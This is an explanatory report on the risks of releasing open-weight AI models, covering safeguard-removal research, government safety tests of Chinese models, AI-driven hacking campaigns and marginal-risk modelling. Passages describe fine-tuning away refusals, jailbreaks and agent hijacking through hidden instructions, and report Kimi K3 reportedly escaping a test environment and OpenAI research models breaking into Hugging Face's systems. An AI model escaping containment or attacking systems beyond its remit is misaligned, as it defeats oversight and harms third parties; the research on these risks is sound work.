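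This is the strongest published evidence that a safeguard can survive after a model is downloaded, but the attack was small. It used about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training and took around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think getting good data would be harder, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost could stop an individual, but it would be less of an obstacle if one well-funded group built such a dataset and shared it.

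Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplying the missing text.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues, a group that overlaps with O'Brien's, point out that experts search for answers better than novices do, so a model that knows no biology may also be bad at finding and using the right papers. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

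O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite scientific documents to include errors and mixed these into the final stage of training. It didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

### Whether filtering would work on a large model

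The *Deep Ignorance* models are small by current standards. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 1/250 of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. They also were not trained as assistants. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

The effect of filtering training data also depends on the type of harm. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for general behaviour such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

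Hacking falls between these. It requires some specialised knowledge, but much of the skill is ordinary programming, and defenders also need to understand attacks. Casper and colleagues name hacking as a case where filtering may not work. Moonshot's decision about K3.1 Pro is therefore a much less certain safeguard than the biology results might suggest.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, some of its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give the reason in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*: developers usually test how often the released model refuses harmful requests, but a determined attacker will change the model first.

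The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good results, in two ways:

1. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
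2. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology version practised on specialist questions while using a web browser. The hacking version practised on 264 security puzzles.

The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

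| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Better than or about equal to DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking |
| Biology, four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking | Never better | Not compared |

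The extra training made gpt-oss much better at biology tasks, partly because it stopped refusing them. The training made little difference in hacking, because gpt-oss had not refused those tasks before and mostly failed for other reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI considered these results when deciding whether to release the model. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could bring the model to the High level and whether releasing it would significantly advance open models' biology capabilities. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuned versions and concluded that they did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

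Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models as they did gpt-oss, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes it look as if gpt-oss added more risk than it probably did, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's decision. The study's other limits do undermine it, because a better-prepared attacker might have got further. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't try to put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

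The study also casts some doubt on data filtering. Besides removing hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents on the subject instead of thinning them out, which may explain why their filter worked better. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter matter a lot, but say filters are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

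OpenAI's conclusion applies to one model in August 2025. The same test might give a less reassuring result for a stronger model such as Kimi K3, which completed a simulated network attack without any malicious fine-tuning.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in an open model, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning slow and expensive. They list 16 technical problems, in five groups, that stand in the way.

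| Group | What researchers don't yet know how to do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Predict which harms filtering prevents; filter well across languages, images and larger models; tell when a model will learn something dangerous from harmless text |
| Tamper-resistant training | Remove knowledge so that it stays removed; plant false beliefs without side effects; stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt |
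| Tests of tampering | Agree on standard tests; decide which kinds of modification to include; find out which attacks are redundant; test thousands of models cheaply |
| Staged release | Keep part of a model secret on a server while users run the rest; make this fast enough to compete; make hardware locks or encryption practical |
| Tracing models | Mark weights so that the mark survives modification; work out which models descend from which; prove how a developer trained a model |

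Safeguards are hard to test, which makes the other problems harder to solve. A defence can look strong against one attack but fail against another, and results change with small details of how the attacker trains the model. Without a standard set of attacks, a developer can choose to test only against those its model resists.

Staged release would let a developer see how people use a model before publishing its weights. In the simplest version, the developer first offers the model only through hosted access. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 was similar. A more ambitious version puts some of the model's layers on the user's machine and keeps the rest on the developer's server. This would slow the model, because the two machines would have to exchange data for every token, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

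Proof of training could settle doubts about claims like Moonshot's. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to show that it had left certain data out of training without revealing all the data it had used. Casper and colleagues say this still takes too much computation for large models, so outsiders have to test Moonshot's finished model or trust its claim.

### Safety tests of Chinese models

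Several of the published tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, which is part of NIST. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

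CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. NIST uses the term agent hijacking for attacks that hide instructions in a message or web page to make an agent follow them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

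Later results are more mixed. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models but not for as long as the closed US models.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. Yet it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. The difference seems to be that only the 30 requests stated a harmful purpose. In fairness to Z.ai, security professionals make requests like the ten tasks as part of their job, and a model that refused them all would be less useful for defence. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

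Kimi K3 also seems permissive. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from building software attacks or attacking simulated networks. The institutes had switched off the hosted safeguards on the US models for these tests, so the results don't show how the models' refusals compare. Kimi K3 also reportedly left a UK AISI test environment, but the institutes' published assessment doesn't mention this.

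Researchers outside government have reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research group FAR.AI, tested V4-Pro's safeguards on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and called the results "stark".

All these tests rely on prompts, so they give only a minimum for how much harmful help users can get from a model. As CAISI acknowledges, people who run an open model themselves can get around its refusals, however well it does on the tests.

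### What developers publish

Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's refusals or its resistance to hijacking. To see how common such omissions are, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten 2025 models, one from each of ten developers, chosen as the developer's most downloaded as of October 2025. They looked for the five types of safeguard in their list of problems.

Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data for safety. They included the reports on all five American models, among them Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite. Of the reports on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, only the Qwen3 report mentioned it, in a few sentences. The report on a model from South Korea's LG did not. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering, and no developer reported tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies.

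Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may do more than it reports. Their survey also leaves out safeguards that a user can easily remove, such as Qwen3Guard, a filter that Alibaba published alongside its models. A business that installs Qwen3Guard gets some of the protection that a hosted service would provide. The survey is a year old, so it doesn't include Z.ai's testing of GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's filtering for K3.1 Pro.

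Western companies also have gaps in their published safety work. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Meta had released its latest open models without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published a way to moderate users' inputs but no tests for dangerous capabilities. They also found no common standard, so one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another releases a similar one after hardly any testing.

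### Origin, openness or investment in safety

CAISI's results could reflect a model's country of origin, its open weights, or how much work its developer put into safety. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured the first explanation in 2025, when he said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

Openness probably explains part of the gap with the closed US models. For the safeguard tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the US models with their hosted filters on, as ordinary customers would use them. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters, as people hosting the models themselves would. The tests fairly compare what users get, but not how well each company trained its model to refuse, because a filter may have blocked some requests that a US model would have answered.

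But openness can't easily explain the whole gap between DeepSeek and the US models, because the US group in the 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, which is also open. If the US group's 8 percent is a simple average over its four models, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, still far below DeepSeek's 94 percent.

Chinese origin isn't a sufficient explanation either. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 are all Chinese open-weight models, and CAISI tested them without added filters, but GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak and hijack than the other two. The most likely reason is that Z.ai put more work into preventing these attacks, though neither Z.ai nor CAISI has published anything that would confirm this. Origin may still matter indirectly if customers or regulators in China ask less of developers on these risks.

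A better test would include open and closed models from both China and the West. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max Preview could represent closed Chinese models, and Mistral Large 4 or gpt-oss could represent open Western ones. The testers would run every open model with and without the same filter, and ask the developers of the closed models to switch their filters off for half the tests.

Whatever the cause, the two main results matter to different people. Someone who wants to misuse a model can pick the most capable open one and remove its refusals, so GLM's stricter refusals do little to stop them. Resistance to hijacking protects the user, who has no reason to remove it. The difference between GLM-5.2 and an older DeepSeek model could matter a great deal to a company choosing an open model to read its email, as long as the company's own fine-tuning doesn't weaken the protection.

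## What a release adds to risk

People who oppose publishing a model's weights usually argue roughly as follows:

1. The model would materially help people who want to do harm.
2. Those people can remove its safeguards.
3. They have no equally good substitute.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. The added harm is greater than the benefit to defenders and other users.

A release adds little harm if the model doesn't help wrongdoers much, or if they already have something as good. A release that does add harm may still be worthwhile, because the model also helps people who protect computer networks or do research. Premise 2 is hard to dispute for refusals, since fine-tuning removes them cheaply, but it's weaker for knowledge the model never learned.

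Premise 4 is true. ARTEX, a program that uses language models to break into computer systems, is a recent example of how little withdrawal helps after publication. Its developer, known online as Autumn-27, published the code in July 2026 and took it down in October because attackers were misusing it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies kept circulating. In late November the security company Infrawatch described more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). ARTEX is code, not weights, but people copy both in the same way.

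A release can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, so there is reason to wait when the risk is unclear. But waiting can also do permanent damage, for example if criminals break into a hospital's computer network that a better model would have helped to protect. The danger from a released model also fades as stronger ones become available. People can still download the original DeepSeek-R1, but an attacker would now choose a stronger model.

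### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. It is the central idea of a method for assessing open models proposed by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, sets out:

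1. Specify who might do what harm with the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence that releasing the weights would add to the risk.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. They also think many disagreements arise because researchers focus on different steps in assessing risk. One researcher might show that a model gives instructions for making a weapon, while another shows that the same instructions are in a textbook. Both can be right, because the textbook reduces the risk the model adds without making the model's answer harmless.

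How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what the model is compared with. In a related policy brief, Bommasani suggests comparing an open model with closed models or with older technology. A model that writes attack code might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, but very little compared with a closed model that anyone can use for a few dollars. The closed model isn't a perfect substitute, though, because its provider can ban the attacker.

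In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues weighed the total risks of releasing very capable models against the benefits, and concluded that some future models might be too dangerous to release, at least at first. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits. Even a release that adds little risk could therefore be unnecessary if hosted access would serve researchers just as well.

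One serious objection to relying on marginal risk is that releases that each add little can together add a lot. On ExploitBench, for example, Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2. Seven gains of that size would take open models from GLM-5.2's score past the average of the leading US models, even though each developer could truthfully say its model was only slightly better than the last one.

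Developers can also use each other's releases to justify their own. If Moonshot and DeepSeek release equally capable models in the same week, each release adds little risk given the other, but together they give attackers something new. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss is open to this criticism because the company took into account that other open models already did about as well on most of its biology tests.

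Assessors could avoid the problem with a fixed baseline, comparing every new model with what people could do before any open model reached a certain level. This suits a government writing one rule for all releases, but it suits a single developer less well, because the developer would be blamed for harm that other companies' models already make possible. A good assessment could report both comparisons.

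### How long withholding delays people

Premise 3 is partly about time. People who can't download a model may steal its weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for another company to release something similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how long withholding weights delays three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunists are attackers with few resources who use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect organisations.

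Suppose that a group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year. Commey assumes the rate is constant, so the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the withheld model would add q to the group's capability, then releasing it immediately adds an expected

q × e^(−λt)

at time t. The group would have had the remaining q × (1 − e^(−λt)) anyway.

Commey sets λ, the yearly rate at which a group would get the capability some other way, at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunists may have almost no other way to get it, so their rate could be close to zero.

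| Time after release | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79q | 0.84q | nearly q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | nearly q |
| 3 years | 0.06q | 0.12q | nearly q |

With these rates, release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, because withholding the model would delay defenders longer. But the table treats the model as equally useful to everyone. In his main calculation, Commey makes it slightly more useful to adversaries, with q at 1.10 for them and 0.95 for defenders. Release then adds more for adversaries during roughly the first seven months and more for defenders after that. At one year it adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so a small change in the assumptions could reverse the order.

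A larger change could reverse it. In Commey's example, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, so after one year the release has added 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

### From delay to harm

These figures describe who gains capability, not what people do with it. Commey therefore multiplies each group's gain by φ, the amount of good or harm the group does with each unit of capability. Over a given period, release is better than withholding if

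φ(defenders) × gain to defenders > φ(adversaries) × gain to adversaries + φ(opportunists) × gain to opportunists + I

where I is the cost of losses that nobody can reverse.

This example uses the one-year figures, leaves out I and the other benefits of release, and assumes that a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated adversaries. Defenders gain 0.50q and adversaries gain 0.39q, so release does more good than harm only if opportunists do less than about 11 percent as much harm as sophisticated adversaries with the same capability. If they do half as much, the total harm is 0.89q and release clearly does more harm than good. In this example, a small change in how much harm opportunists do matters more than the difference in delay between adversaries and defenders.

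Commey's full model also includes benefits such as privacy and competition, a penalty for irreversibility, and safeguards that adversaries can remove but that deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. He uses it to score four policies (higher is better), first with one main set of assumptions and then with 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Score with main assumptions | Share of combinations in which it is best |
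|---|---|---|
| Keep the model hosted | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publish immediately with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Publish immediately with minimal safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the range Commey chose for each assumption, so they aren't probabilities. Keeping the model hosted was best in 32.3 percent of combinations when he widened the ranges and 7.7 percent when he narrowed them. Hosting was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. How quickly adversaries find substitutes mattered less, changing the share from 25.3 to 12.9 percent.

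Safeguards may deter less than the assumed 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, because opportunists can download models that other people have already modified not to refuse requests.

Early access for defenders helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders do this at a rate of μ per year and have a head start of τ years, their chance of finishing in time is

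μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey sets μ at 2.5, or about five months on average. A one-year head start then works 70 percent of the time. A two-week head start, about as long as Z.ai's delay before it published GLM-5.3, works 9 percent of the time. Z.ai did use those weeks to warn organisations about weaknesses in their systems, according to Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson, so some of them may have acted quickly.

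All of these rates are assumptions. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long real adversaries take to find a substitute and how many new attackers a release creates. The capability lag doesn't measure λ either. An open model might match a closed one after six months, but an attacker may not have the hardware to run it, or may already have been using the closed one through a stolen account. The equations can help identify which facts would change a release decision, but they aren't enough to determine whether a particular model should be released.

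### The DeepSeek attacks in 14 countries

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that a China-linked espionage group used ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing platform, with DeepSeek and another commercial language model. The group, which CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA, attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, defence companies and telecommunications providers. One of its ARTEX controllers directed attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes the main figures from the investigation.

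ARTEX gives a separately supplied language model a command line and other tools, divides an intrusion into tasks, and assigns them to several AI agents. In this campaign, a human operator gave the agents instructions in Mandarin. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had installed malware or explored the network at nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, but that figure includes cases where it had only moderate confidence (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026).

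The campaign supports premise 1, mainly because of its speed. A CrowdStrike executive said attackers working by hand typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. This lets a small team attack many more targets. But Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, which it has seen several Chinese and North Korean state groups using, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

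VAPOR PANDA probably did not need DeepSeek's model. iTnews notes that ARTEX's documentation suggests the tool can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weeks earlier, an attacker had used ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude against South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Amazon also found attackers stealing the keys to other people's AI accounts and using them to pay for more attacks. Premise 3 looks weak for VAPOR PANDA, because the group has been active since 2021 and had a second commercial model available in the same campaign.

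Still, attackers had reasons to prefer DeepSeek. The FBI said in a November alert that Chinese models were the most common in ARTEX systems under attackers' control, and that DeepSeek's smaller Flash models dominated. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the FBI's explanation that the models are cheap and fairly capable, and show no obvious guardrails when a user presents an attack as a security test. Even a more capable closed model is a worse substitute if it sometimes refuses requests, costs more, and its provider may close the attacker's account.

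It is also unclear whether VAPOR PANDA downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used a hosted service. If it used a hosted service, the campaign is poor evidence against publishing weights, because a closed model with the same price and weak refusals would have been just as helpful. If the group ran the weights on its own machines, no provider could have detected or stopped the attacks.

People outside state-linked groups also use ARTEX. The FBI says it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. CrowdStrike thinks one person based in China was probably behind the South Korean attacks, in which the FBI says data on about 67,000 people was stolen. If so, a lone attacker did serious damage with the help of a closed model.

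Another lone attacker had less success with DeepSeek. The security company Palo Alto Networks studied a man in Zhuhai, China, who connected a DeepSeek model to an AI agent and directed it through the messaging app Telegram. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, the agent chose software flaws to attack, but all three of its reported attempts to exploit them on its own failed. The man stole some data by exploiting another flaw manually. The two cases suggest that a lone attacker's success depends on much more than whether a model's weights are public. They don't show that Claude is more dangerous than DeepSeek, because the attackers used different tools against different targets.

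Current attacks of this kind are also fairly easy to notice, which matters for the fifth step of Kapoor's method. One group using ARTEX caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools sacrifice stealth for speed but warns that later versions may be harder to detect. Defenders also have to react quickly, since the same group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

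### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

The best-known case of a defender relying on open weights is Hugging Face's response to an attack in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, and the company had to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agent had done and which passwords and keys it had reached.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. To analyse the attack, they had to submit the attacker's actual commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the company's account, quoted in The Stack, it then switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from reaching an outside company. Anthropic's Fable 5 was among the models that didn't work, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese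 model did*. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the hosted models were also slower and more expensive.

Jernite said GLM-5.2 helped to "contain" the attack. Hugging Face's written account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes a smaller role for the model, in the forensic analysis. It lists conventional measures for dealing with the breach, such as replacing the affected credentials and tightening access to the company's servers.

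The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and identified an unreleased research model as the main one responsible. Keeping that model's weights private did not prevent it from attacking another company, though Commey points out that publishing them would not necessarily have done so either.

The episode is good evidence for one part of the argument for release. A safeguard that blocks defenders and attackers alike can hurt defenders more, because attackers may be using a model without safeguards. But nobody has measured how often this happens, and Hugging Face did not publish a comparison of GLM-5.2 with other models on the same material.

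That comparison matters because other models can provide the same benefits as a new release. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral Large 3 were already available to download in July. If either could have done the same analysis, Hugging Face needed an open model but not GLM-5.2 in particular, and the marginal benefit of releasing it was small. People who ask critics to measure marginal risk should measure marginal benefit in the same way.

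There are ways to help defenders in an emergency without releasing a model publicly. Commey suggests that AI companies could give identified incident responders a special mode with fewer refusals and careful records of its use. Organisations that run critical infrastructure could also keep a vetted model on their own servers without anyone publishing its weights. Large organisations might manage either, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software probably couldn't, and would benefit more from a free download. Hugging Face itself recommends keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a capable local model ready before an attack.

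### Biological weapons

In biology, researchers rely mainly on tests of what models know and can work out. These tests are weaker evidence about misuse than a record of an actual attack, because a person with good instructions still needs materials and laboratory skills.

In one of the most direct tests of an open model, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could. In biology, the resulting model did no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level, and only slightly better than other open models. So in August 2025, the evidence for premises 1 and 3 was fairly weak for this one model.

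Open models have improved since. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more readily than US models did, which shows that its refusals are weaker, but not that its answers would help someone make a weapon. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong in November that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do harm. This is only a forecast, but his company releases models, so he has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

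A very small rise in the chance of an attack could also matter a great deal. If a release added a one-in-100,000 chance of an attack that killed a million people, the expected number of deaths would rise by ten. No multiple-choice test could detect a change that small. Critics of release can therefore say that the lack of clear evidence is not reassuring, while supporters can reply that the same reasoning would justify banning almost any useful source of biological knowledge. Better tests wouldn't fully resolve this disagreement, because it is partly about who should have to provide the evidence.

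Defenders are also less likely to prepare in time. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but vaccines and hospital capacity take much longer. If protection against a new biological threat took five years on average (μ = 0.2), then at Commey's rate for sophisticated adversaries, even defenders with an unlimited head start would succeed only 17 percent of the time.

Caution therefore makes more sense for biology than for hacking, even though the evidence of actual misuse is much stronger for hacking. A cautious developer need not withhold the whole model, since it may be able to filter its training data and publish weights that lack the most dangerous knowledge.

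### If another country publishes anyway

Many supporters of release argue that withholding a model is pointless if a company in another country will publish one just as good. Commey considers a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model does not reduce that state's capability and can deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss to outweigh the harm to defenders.

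When anyone can download a foreign model, withholding a domestic one prevents less misuse and deprives defenders of less, because opportunists and defenders can both use the foreign model instead. If the two models were equivalent, releasing the domestic one would add little harm and little protection, and the decision would depend on other matters, such as competition or whether people trust the foreign model.

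The usual reply is that withholding weights still matters for the most capable models, because no open-weight model matches them. A US company would achieve little by withholding a model no better than Kimi K3, but withholding one of the strongest closed models would deny attackers a much better hacking tool than any they can download.

Commey's equations give a rough idea of how long this lasts. He adds the rates for different routes to a substitute. If adversaries could get a comparable model by theft or other means at a rate of 0.5 a year, releasing the model would add 0.61q to their capability after one year. If comparable foreign open models also arrived at a rate of 1.5 a year, an average wait of eight months, the total rate would be 2, and release would add only 0.14q after one year. It would still add 0.61q after three months. Foreign releases shorten the period in which withholding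 weights is useful, but they don't eliminate it.

Those months help only if defenders use them. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview, one of its most capable hacking models, out of general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive work. Withholding weights can also lengthen the delay. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its best weights, rival developers could distil or fine-tune them without getting around account bans.

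Chinese companies also look less likely than they did in the summer to publish everything they build. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These changes weaken the claim that one country's restraint is always futile because nobody else will show any. They aren't evidence that American restraint persuaded Chinese companies to follow, however, because Ding and Anderson link them to a Chinese proposal for export restrictions.

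### Who holds which position

Among American developers, Anthropic argues that requirements should become stricter as a model's capabilities grow. This position relies mostly on premise 1. OpenAI took a similar position in 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, in written testimony to the US Senate, supported licensing or registration for the most capable models. OpenAI has since published the weights of gpt-oss but kept its best models closed.

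Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open weights in a 2024 essay, and much of his case was commercial. He said businesses wanted to customise their models, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that they could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of GPT-4o. He also argued that openness improves security, but Commey notes that extra users add protection only if they put protections in place.

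Researchers hold a range of views on releasing weights. Kapoor and colleagues see significant benefits in open models and want better evidence of marginal risk. Seger and colleagues would withhold the most dangerous models at first. Casper and colleagues value open research but regard safeguarding open models as an unsolved technical problem. Vinicius Santana Gomes suggests in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, supports removing material on cyberattacks from training data but told Bloomberg that this is "not perfect".

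Some civil society groups have taken part in this research. Kapoor's co-authors included Kevin Bankston and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Stella Biderman of the nonprofit EleutherAI. EleutherAI researchers also helped write *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtering biology out of training data. EleutherAI has therefore worked on both the case for openness and ways to make releases safer.

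Companies on both sides have a financial interest in their position. Keeping a model hosted protects the developer's subscription income, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer that publishes weights may win users and weaken a competitor, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. Commey concludes that a company's own preference is a poor guide to what is best for society.

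## Whether weights from abroad can be trusted

People who use a foreign model also take on some risk themselves. Discussions of Chinese models often conflate four worries, although each needs different evidence and precautions.

| Worry | What would count as evidence | Does running the weights yourself remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted service sends data abroad | Network records, the company's terms, the laws it operates under | Yes |
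| Answers are politically slanted or censored | The same questions put to several models and scored the same way | No, but fine-tuning can reduce it |
| The model writes insecure code by accident | Many coding tasks, repeated with and without the suspect wording | No |
| Someone planted a hidden behaviour on purpose | A trigger that reliably causes harm, and signs that somebody intended it | No |

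### Data sent to a hosted service

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Chinese developers are also subject to the country's National Intelligence Law, which lets the state demand their help (Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*).

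The committee's finding is about DeepSeek's own service. Weights can't open a network connection, so if a hospital runs them on its own servers, its records stay there unless the software around the model sends them somewhere. An agent with internet access could send them out if an attacker hijacked it, but so could an agent built on any other model.

Interconnects reported in May 2025 that many Western companies avoided running Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own machines. Some of the people involved knew that weights can't send data back to their creators, but they worried about what the models would write.

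### Political narratives

CAISI measured political slant in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. It used 190 questions in English and Chinese, according to iHLS, and checked the answers for misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. A model's score is the average percentage of these claims that its answers agree with.

DeepSeek V3.1 echoed 5 percent of these narratives in English and 12 percent in Chinese, while the US models echoed 2 to 3 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST summarised the results by saying that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of the narratives as the US models did. The difference is real, but the ratio sounds more alarming than the scores, especially in English.

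CAISI later ran a larger version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones.

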